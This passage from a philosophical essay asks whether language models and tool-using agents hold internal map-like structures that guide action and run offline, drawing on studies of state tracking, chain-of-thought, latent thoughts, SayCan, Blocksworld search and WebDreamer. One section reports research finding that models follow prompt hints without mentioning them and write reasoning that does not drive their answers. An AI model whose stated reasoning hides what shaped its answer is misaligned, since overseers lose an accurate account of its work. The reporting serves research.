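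Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a picture that makes this vivid. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory returns to what it was when you came in, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You may still solve the problem, but only because the board carries your results from one interval to the next. In symbols,

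$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $S_0$ is the user's text, $M$ is one forward pass together with the choice of a token, and $\oplus$ adds that token to the end. No single application of $M$ works through the puzzle.

Whether writing the rows is offline use depends on what we count as the system. If the system is one forward pass, the rows are current input, and writing them isn't offline use. If it is the whole loop, the rows are the system's own intermediate states.

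Three good reasons support choosing the single pass. First, the question is whether a model's internal structures work like maps, and the text is outside the network, where anyone can read or change it. Second, if the text counts as part of the system, it is hard to explain why an atlas the model consults should not. Third, pre-training scores each pass separately, so it never rewards a base model for reaching a result through a series of steps.

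But the single-pass argument would also rule out offline use in emulators, since each step of an emulator only responds to the previous step's output. It would likewise rule out offline use in a brain examined a tenth of a second at a time, and in any other process divided finely enough.

The loop is also the more consistent choice for anyone who says that a model acts by writing, because a forward pass alone writes nothing. The training history of models rewarded for correct final answers supports the same choice. If training sets a model's task, as Williams holds, then the task of these models is to reach the right answer at the end of a series of passes.

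Perhaps the best reply to the objection is that a model can be in contact with the written steps without being in contact with their target. Gładziejewski's map reader in Europe looks at a map of Tokyo the whole time but is still detached from Tokyo. The written rows stand in for the table in the same way, so a model that keeps rereading them can still be working offline.

This reply establishes offline use by the loop if the loop really uses the rows, but it doesn't show that anything in the network resembles the table.

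### If nothing is written

Suppose the user asks for a one-letter reply. The model then has to get from the question to "A" in a single pass, and its activations have to carry whatever it works out on the way. They might carry:

- the whole seating, brought up to date after each swap;
- only C's seat, which changes from 3 to 2 to 4, and the fact that A is in seat 1;
- a single combined rearrangement, in which B takes C's old seat, C takes D's and D takes B's.

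A model that used the combined rearrangement would get the right answer without ever representing the seating in which C faced E.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a very similar task. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the resulting order, but it never received its own answers as input.

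To find out how the models did this, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence and checked how much they had to restore to bring back the original answer. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, as one would expect if the models combined neighboring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. If the models had updated the order one step at a time, the stretch would have grown by one rearrangement per layer. Seven layers are enough to combine 100 rearrangements in pairs this way, because $2^7 = 128$.

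Some of the models also took a shortcut by first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. For six people at a table, this would leave 360 of the 720 seatings. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

These models may do something like offline use, because the combined rearrangement isn't stated in the input and depends on how the moves relate to one another. But computing it resembles adding up the legs of a walk to find out how far north and east you will end up. The sum gives the destination but not what you would pass on the way, so you couldn't use it to notice that the third leg crosses a river.

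These were small models trained specifically on the task, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanism for situations described in ordinary language. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models without such training. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, give instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the".

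In CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The box's earlier contents also didn't appear in earlier layers than its final contents, though they would if the model carried out the instructions one after another. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from the whole text at once, after it is clear which box the question is about, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as it reads.

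A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a structure is missing, since the first linear probes of the Othello network also did poorly. But Tang and colleagues have other evidence. They found that the models handle removal with a kind of tag that makes the removed object a less likely answer for any box, not only the one it was taken from. From this they predicted several kinds of mistake, which the models then made. A system that used a map of the boxes would not be expected to make these mistakes, since taking a jar out of one box on the map leaves the other boxes unchanged.

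Models have improved greatly on the same task, but this doesn't establish what internal structure they use. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that models trained only on text failed it completely, even with 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that the skill now appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and that language models do better than people on natural stories. A model could reach that level by getting very good at collecting the relevant sentences.

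### What the text holds and what the network adds

Writing out steps changes how a network solves such problems. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a small network with GPT-2's design on tasks with 60 possible states, including one about rearranging five objects. The network received a list of moves and wrote down the state after each move. It was nearly perfect even on long sequences, while versions that didn't write out the states failed as the sequences got longer.

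Activation patching showed that each step depends most on the first layer's processing of the current move and on the late layers at the last state the network had written. The researchers could match 90% of the final layer's neurons to particular resulting states. So the network computes each new state from one state and one move.

Step-by-step reasoning follows the emulator's rule, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = g(\hat{x}_t, u_t)$. The text holds the current state $\hat{x}_t$, and the network's weights contain $g$. Neither can simulate anything alone, because the text doesn't change by itself and the network has no other record of how far it has got.

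The resemblance to the target can also be in either the text or the network. In this experiment each state was a single token, and a single token doesn't resemble an order of five objects. The network's rule matches the target instead, because it leads from token to token just as the moves lead from order to order. In the seating puzzle, the row of letters has the same order as the people, so the text is already partly a map. The network needs to resemble the target less when the text already resembles it.

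A person who can't keep six seats in mind would write the same three rows on paper. We would still say that this person worked out the seating offline, but we would be more hesitant to say that they have a map of the table in their head. Likewise, the model seems to work out the seating offline, but it is less clear that it has an internal map of the table.

Levy and colleagues think a model's tokens differ from notes on a scratchpad, because people's notes supplement a memory that continues without them, whereas the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. A person whose paper is taken away after the second row may still remember where C was, but a model whose rows are deleted has to start again from the question.

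That is correct, but the whiteboard comparison leaves out that later passes can also use the activations at earlier tokens. Levy and colleagues point out that these add no information, because the network would compute the same activations from the same text. But they can contain results that the text doesn't state. For example, at the "C" in the second row, the network might compute that E is opposite and use this later. Some of the simulation could therefore happen in activations spread across the tokens, which is how Wu and colleagues' network stored its sines.

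The model may also use the text differently from how a reader would. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which depends on the earlier ones. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead, subtract ten from each number when reading it, and still arrive at 42. Similarly, a model could write a seating that looks wrong to us but use it correctly, or ignore what it wrote even though it looks right.

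Even a single intermediate result can help a model. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, trained a Llama 3 model to transform sentences, for example by making a sentence passive and then turning it into a question. The model did better on new combinations of changes when the researchers supplied the sentence that results from the first change. This suggests it had trouble producing or keeping that sentence internally. The result provides little evidence about simulation, since rewriting a sentence doesn't require a model of what the sentence is about.

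### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A model could write good steps but get its answer some other way. Researchers discuss this as the faithfulness of chains of thought. "Faithfulness" can mean either that the steps mention everything that influenced the answer or that the answer depends on the steps.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies by Turpin, Chen and their colleagues in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. These studies show that the written steps are incomplete, but that matters little here. For offline use, the question is whether the answer depends on the steps, and it may do so even if they omit the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the usual tests for this dependence, which are to cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes.

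In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large models trained to reason, at various points and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations up to a given point, and had another language model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

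On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the answer could be read from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes, the forced answers and the text reader all started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probes' accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two tests was weaker.

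The forced answers are better evidence than the probes that the remaining steps did not guide the answer, because the model itself gives the answer without them. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the text written on MMLU therefore did not guide the model's answers in any way these tests could measure.

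*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examines individual steps and counts a step as necessary if the model can't do without it. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary on tests of sentiment and school mathematics. In o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, between 74% and 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on medical questions.

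Low figures like these don't prove that a model ignores its steps, because it may reach the answer another way when a step is missing. Judging whether a film review is favorable also doesn't require simulating anything, so even if a model depended on its steps in such a task, that wouldn't show offline use of a structure.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the written reasoning for a different question, keeping the amount of reasoning the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.8% to 43.4% in Llama 3 8B and from 75.2% to 25.3% in Llama 2 7B, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve. So the text controls the answer, at least in these models. But the borrowed reasoning probably ended with its own conclusion, and a model that only copied that conclusion would do just as badly. Exchanging D and E in the second row of the seating puzzle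 would avoid this problem, because the altered row doesn't contain the answer and the model would have to work it out from the new arrangement.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. If so, the same model may use its steps for some puzzles and not others. A large model may well solve a puzzle with two swaps without writing anything, in which case any rows it does write play no part in producing the answer. With twenty swaps, it would be more likely to need the rows, and a mistake in the fifth should then carry through to the end.

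### Thoughts without words

Some models reason without writing down every step. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that replaces some or all of the written steps with vectors, which researchers call latent thoughts. A model trained with Coconut takes its final activations directly as its next input, instead of turning them into a word and reading that word back. Its intermediate states stay inside the network, so if they worked like the rows of the seating puzzle, they would be a good example of an internal structure in offline use.

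Hao and colleagues trained such a model to find paths through a network of connected concepts. They argued that each latent thought holds several possible next steps at once, and that the model gradually concentrates on those that lead to the goal. If so, the process is much like trying out routes on a map. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes several variations that others have since developed. CODI, for example, trains a model's latent thoughts to do the job of written reasoning, and "soft thinking" feeds the model blends of words instead of single words.

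Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether small models of this kind need their latent thoughts. They measured accuracy with the thoughts in place and after removing them:

| Model | Paths: with thoughts | Paths: without | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Arithmetic: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages of training mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
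| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens instead of thoughts | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut finds paths just as well without its latent thoughts, so its success doesn't depend on any search they seem to contain. The last model in the table shows the same pattern of narrowing toward the goal without ever feeding its activations back, so the pattern isn't evidence that the feedback loop carries out a search.

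Arithmetic is more promising. Besides removing the thoughts, Aswal and colleagues ran the models on one problem while inserting all the thoughts from another. In Coconut and CODI, this recovered the other problem's answer better than any other replacement did. The thoughts can therefore override the prompt, which is the kind of control that offline use requires. It is less clear what information they carry, because the researchers could only sometimes read intermediate results from them, and the match with the correct order of steps got much worse in later thoughts.

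Thoughts can also control an answer without improving it. In the Coconut model with mixed training stages, the thoughts strongly influenced arithmetic answers, but removing all of them raised accuracy by about eight points, to its highest level, which counts against action guidance.

Results from larger models are less encouraging for latent thoughts. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues swapped latent thoughts between questions, as they had done with written reasoning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, so it apparently didn't matter which question the thoughts belonged to.

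Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter model that he trained to play chess with latent thoughts. It made legal moves 61% of the time. Replacing its thoughts with random noise, or with one fixed vector for every position, made no measurable difference, and removing them did slight harm. Replacing them with zeros cut legal moves to 9%, probably because a vector of zeros is so unlike anything in the model's training that it disrupts the rest of the computation. An experimenter who had tried only zeros would instead have concluded that the model relies on its thoughts to track the board. This is one study of one rather weak player, but it shows why an experiment on latent thoughts has to replace them with normal thoughts about a different situation, as the exchange of D and E does for the written rows.

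## Systems that act through tools and simulate first

A language model's output can also be a command. If a program runs the code that a model writes, clicks the links it selects or passes its instructions to a robot, the output changes something outside the network, and the results come back as new input. Gładziejewski counts judging and guessing as action, so a model doesn't need tools to meet the action-guidance condition. But with tools, it clearly intervenes in its surroundings, and it can simulate what an action would do before taking it.

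*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large but otherwise ordinary case. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, and at the peak about 64 instances of the model ran at once. In the later stages, a program ran Bun's tests and saved the error messages. For each failing test, one instance proposed a fix, two others reviewed it, and another applied their suggestions. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

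This is plainly action, but it needn't involve offline use. A system that tests every edit can use the results to correct its course, like the captain who can see the lighthouse. With enough attempts, it could succeed with only a rough model of the code.

The reviews look more like offline use, such as studying a map at home. The reviewing instances received only the changed code and had to find what was wrong with it. One wrote that the new code would hand some memory to another library to close, free it before the library had finished, and then free it again. The code had compiled cleanly, and the review described events that hadn't happened yet. But freeing memory twice is a common bug, so the model may have recognized a familiar pattern instead of working through the events.

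The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, code inside an assertion always runs, but the Rust assertion that the model chose is removed from release builds, along with the code inside it. One would expect such mistakes from a system that matched the two texts rather than modelling what the programs do. Still, 19 is a small number for a change of about a million lines, and a human translator could easily make the same mistakes.

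### A robot in a kitchen

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a kitchen robot. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". Given an instruction $i$, it chooses the skill $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$p(\ell_\pi\mid i)\;p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi).$$

The language model supplies $p(\ell_\pi\mid i)$, the probability that the skill's description $\ell_\pi$ comes next in a plan for carrying out the instruction $i$. A separate network uses the camera image to estimate $p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi)$, the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state $s$. The robot carries out the chosen skill, the program adds the skill's description to the prompt, and the process repeats.

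Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives 50% to "pick up the sponge" and 30% to "find a sponge". If no sponge is in view, the other network might estimate the chances of success at 10% and 90%. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. Without the network that reads the camera image, it planned correctly for 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. Removing the language model had an even larger effect. The robot completed none of the instructions when its controller received them directly, and 9% when each was first matched to the nearest known command.

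SayCan uses both networks to choose the robot's next skill, but neither predicts how a skill will change the kitchen. The language model's prompt lists the earlier skills whether or not they worked, and the other network responds only to the current scene.

### One structure for both jobs

Gładziejewski's conditions apply to a single structure, not to a system as a whole. He argues that predictive coding theory posits "action-guiding, detachable, structural models", so the structure that guides action must also be detachable. A system could meet each condition with a different part and still contain nothing that works like a map.

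A ship's autopilot might hold its course by a compass while a computer in the cadets' classroom simulates voyages through the same waters. Taken together, the ship's equipment both steers and simulates. But the autopilot only responds to the current reading, like a thermostat. The simulator guides nothing, like the satnav in the shop window, so a misplaced reef on the classroom charts would not change the ship's course.

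By contrast, a misprint on the ring-road map causes the same errors on the road and at home. Matching errors like these are good evidence that one structure both guides action and is used offline.

Simulating can be part of steering. If the ship's officers ran the simulator before each change of course and used the results to choose the safest route, the simulator's charts would guide the ship, and a misplaced reef on those charts could cause it to run aground.

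In SayCan, a language model influences a robot without seeing the kitchen the robot works in. The model's contribution therefore counts as decoupled on the purely causal definition, but so would that of a recipe taped to the refrigerator. The stricter condition requires a system to work out what would follow from an action and choose accordingly, which SayCan's language model does not seem to do.

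### Moving blocks in advance

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built a system that works more like the officers. It solves Blocksworld puzzles, which ask for a series of moves that rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks. The same language model rates possible moves and predicts their results, and a program searches through the possibilities. Each round of the search goes roughly like this:

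1. The program follows promising moves from the starting arrangement until it reaches one that it hasn't explored further.
2. It lists the legal moves from there, and the model predicts how each would change the blocks.
3. It scores each move by how probable the model finds it and how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement meets.
4. It keeps adding the highest-scoring move until it reaches the goal or a limit on length.
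5. It uses the scores along this path to update its estimate of each move's value.

When the program decides which moves to follow, it picks the move $a$ in arrangement $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the move's estimated value, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N(c(s,a))$ is the number of visits to the arrangement that the move leads to, and $w$ is a weight. Suppose $w$ is 1 and the program has visited an arrangement nine times. A move with an estimated value of 0.6 that it has tried eight times gets 1.12, and a move worth 0.4 that it has tried once gets 1.88. The program therefore returns to the neglected move, in case it is better than it first seemed.

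Hao and colleagues tested the method on 201 puzzles with LLaMA-33B, a model with 33 billion parameters. They grouped the puzzles by how many moves the shortest solution takes:

| | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten written plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with 10 rounds of search | 100% | 86% | 26% |
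| LLaMA-33B with 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

In one puzzle, the model's own plan began by putting the orange block on the red one, which met one of the goal's conditions but made it impossible to meet another. The search made the same mistake in its early rounds, then backtracked and found a plan that worked. The system rejected a move because of what would have followed from it, as one would hope to see in offline use.

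More attempts alone can't explain the improvement, because ten written plans did little better than one. But apart from the model's predictions, the program also helps by excluding illegal moves and comparing every predicted arrangement with the goal. An experimenter could separate these contributions by making the predictions gradually less accurate without changing the rest of the program. If the system exploits the match between predicted and actual arrangements, it should solve fewer puzzles as the match gets worse.

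Results from other tasks don't settle how much the program contributes. On school mathematics, which has no list of legal moves, the search got 48.6% of answers right, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten chains of thought. But on logic puzzles, where the model had to evaluate its own steps, the search raised the share of correct proofs from 65% to 79%.

With a larger model, Llama-2 70B, the researchers tried puzzles that take up to 12 moves. In their harder setting, ten rounds of search solved 74% of the six-move puzzles but only 9% of the 12-move ones. Prediction errors may have built up over longer plans, as they do in an emulator without feedback. But longer plans also allow far more combinations of moves, and ten rounds may have been too few to find one that works.

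### Simulating a click

Blocksworld puzzles end with a written plan. A web agent, by contrast, has to act, observe the result and act again, and it can't always undo what it did. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, give the example of submitting an order on Amazon. A search that tries out real clicks might buy something, so their agent, WebDreamer, simulates the clicks first:

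$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\ \text{score}\big(\text{sim}(o_t,a)\big).$$

Here $o_t$ is the page the agent currently sees, and $a$ is one of several actions proposed by a language model. For each action, a model writes a short description of how the page would change, which is $\text{sim}(o_t,a)$. Given another prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the predicted result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The program averages these scores over several simulations, performs the action with the highest average, and repeats the cycle with the real new page. To find a disk in an online shop, for instance, the agent might compare clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box.

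This fits partial detachment well, since the agent evaluates pages that it hasn't opened, and what it sees after each click corrects it.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the simulation guides the agent's choice of action. When they removed it and had GPT-4o score the proposed actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than one that acts without comparing options, and much worse than the full system. So the predictions improve the agent's choices beyond what scoring the options does alone.

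They then varied which model makes the predictions. They trained Dreamer-7B, for example, by taking a small model called Qwen2-VL-7B and giving it 3.1 million examples of how actions change web pages. The table gives the share of tasks completed in three sets of tests, first without predictions and then with each model predicting the results:

| Set of tests | No predictions | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Dreamer-7B | GPT-4o |
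|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 17.2% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.3% | 24.0% | 25.0% |

The comparison between Qwen2-VL-7B and Dreamer-7B is the most useful because the two models differ only in their training on web pages. If that training made the predictions more accurate, the agent's success depends on how well the predictions match the web, as exploited similarity requires. Dreamer-7B's gains are small but all positive, at 11, 4 and 5 additional tasks. It also writes shorter descriptions than GPT-4o, with fewer irrelevant details, so some of its benefit could come from style rather than accuracy.

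The agent's offline use helped most when it simulated a single step, and the benefit shrank with two or three. The model tended to propose useful-looking actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted, so after a few steps every option looked fairly good. An agent with an accurate map of the website would notice that those actions weren't available.

Others have continued both lines of work. According to Gu and colleagues, Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues (2025) also gave web agents predicted outcomes, using models trained on a small amount of data from the agent's domain. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), which aims to make tree search more efficient, applies Hao and colleagues' method to ten Blocksworld problems with Claude models. Claude's interface doesn't provide the probability of each move, so a separate evaluator guided the search. Ten problems are too few to show how well the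 newer models simulate, but this substitution shows how easily one can replace a part of such a system.

Some searches of this kind don't simulate the world. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), an overview of the field, contrasts Hao and colleagues' method with Retro-Search, which evaluates a reasoning step by continuing to a final answer and checking that answer. Retro-Search looks ahead in an argument and doesn't have to predict what would happen to blocks or web pages.

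### Where the simulation is

In the Blocksworld system, the program's search tree looks most like a map. Its points stand for arrangements of blocks and its connections for moves, as a road map's dots and lines stand for towns and roads. The system uses the tree to choose a plan without moving any blocks. But ordinary software stores the tree, so it is not evidence about a language model's internal structures.

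The tree is only as accurate as the predictions in it. As in step-by-step reasoning, the text holds the current arrangement, and the model's weights hold the rules for changing it. Those rules could be simple. For example, after "pick up the orange block", the hand holds the orange block, which is no longer on top of anything. A few rules like this cover every arrangement, so a model could predict accurately without an internal map of the stacks.

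The same network predicts the results of moves and chooses moves, but it need not use the same structure for both, since a network can contain many structures. Hao and colleagues also use different prompts for the two tasks. LLaMA-33B's predictions were good enough for the search to solve 88% of the four-move puzzles, while its own plans solved only 2%. Some of that difference is due to the list of legal moves and the comparison with the goal. Still, whatever lets the model predict the result of a move seems to improve its choices very little until a program prompts the model for the prediction and uses it. Newer models may be better at using such predictions without a program's help.

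With Dreamer-7B, prediction and choice take place in different networks, but one structure could still meet both conditions. A structure inside Dreamer-7B could guide the agent through the description that GPT-4o reads, just as the groove in the toy car guides the wheels through the rudder. GPT-4o would then be part of the structure's consumer. To find out whether such a structure exists, an experimenter would have to examine and change Dreamer-7B's internals, not just replace the whole model.

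Researchers can also compare the internal representations of a system that acts with those of a system that only handles text. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a small network to follow 108 instructions, such as "go to the red ball", in a simulated grid of rooms. The network learned by imitating a program that could already carry out the instructions. It had no prior training on text, so only the demands of acting shaped how it encoded the instructions.

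Milano and Nolfi then compared these encodings with those of language models such as LLaMA and Qwen. The encodings scored 0.70 to 0.73 against those of the language models on a nearest-neighbor measure of alignment, where 1 is perfect. The language models aligned with one another only slightly more closely. Alignment with BERT, an older kind of language model, was much weaker. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures.

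This is some evidence that text alone can produce a structure suitable for guiding action. But the instructions all combine a few verbs, colors and objects, and any network that distinguishes these might arrange them in a similar way. The comparison also covers only how the networks encode instructions, not how they track rooms or predict the results of moves. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the language models use the structure.

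### Whether the choice follows the state

Agents often write down memories, reasons and plans before they act. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) proposes a protocol for testing whether these affect what the agents do. For example, an agent choosing between two suppliers might have a note that it promised the order to supplier B. Changing the promise should change the choice, but changing the color of B's logo should not.

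In Jia's main test, a model picks one of six responses, such as option A, option B or a veto. The experimenter fixes the right response to each change beforehand and keeps that label out of the prompt. The score is, in simplified form,

$$B=\Pr(\text{right action}\mid\text{relevant change})-\Pr(\text{wrong action}\mid\text{irrelevant change}).$$

A model that ignores its notes gets a low score, and so does one that reacts to everything. Further tests remove the decisive information or replace it with information from another case. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the full information, but only 3.7% of the time when Jia removed the decisive part completely. Less thorough removals made little difference on average across four models, so an experimenter who doesn't remove every trace of the information could wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use it.

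In a smaller experiment, two other models reached perfect accuracy with the decisive part alone, but it contained a code for the action, so they only had to copy it. When Jia substituted the decisive part from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-max 53%. The models responded to the text but didn't reliably check whether it applied.

A more realistic test gave models 300 reports of problems in real software and asked them to name the files that needed changing. Adding a score for how closely a model's choices followed the relevant information improved forecasts of whether the right file would be among its top three. The improvement was from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

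Jia says that "causal" refers only to the experimenter's changes to the prompt. The paper doesn't claim that the models are agents, that they think like people or that their reasoning causes their actions. The "state" in these tests is text in the prompt rather than a pattern of activations, and a single instruction would pass the tests as easily as a map. The protocol tests whether something controls the choice, which is one part of what action guidance requires.

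The same approach would work well for agents that simulate. In WebDreamer, an experimenter could swap the descriptions of what two clicks would do and see whether the agent's choice changes to match. To test the same-structure requirement, the experimenter would have to make the change inside the model. If a model has learned the layout of a website, for example, an experimenter could alter its activations so that the link to "Returns" takes the place of the link to "Orders". The experimenter would then ask the model to predict where each link leads and, in separate runs, have it navigate the site without writing any predictions. If the model uses a single structure for both tasks, it should make the same mistakes in its predictions and its clicks.
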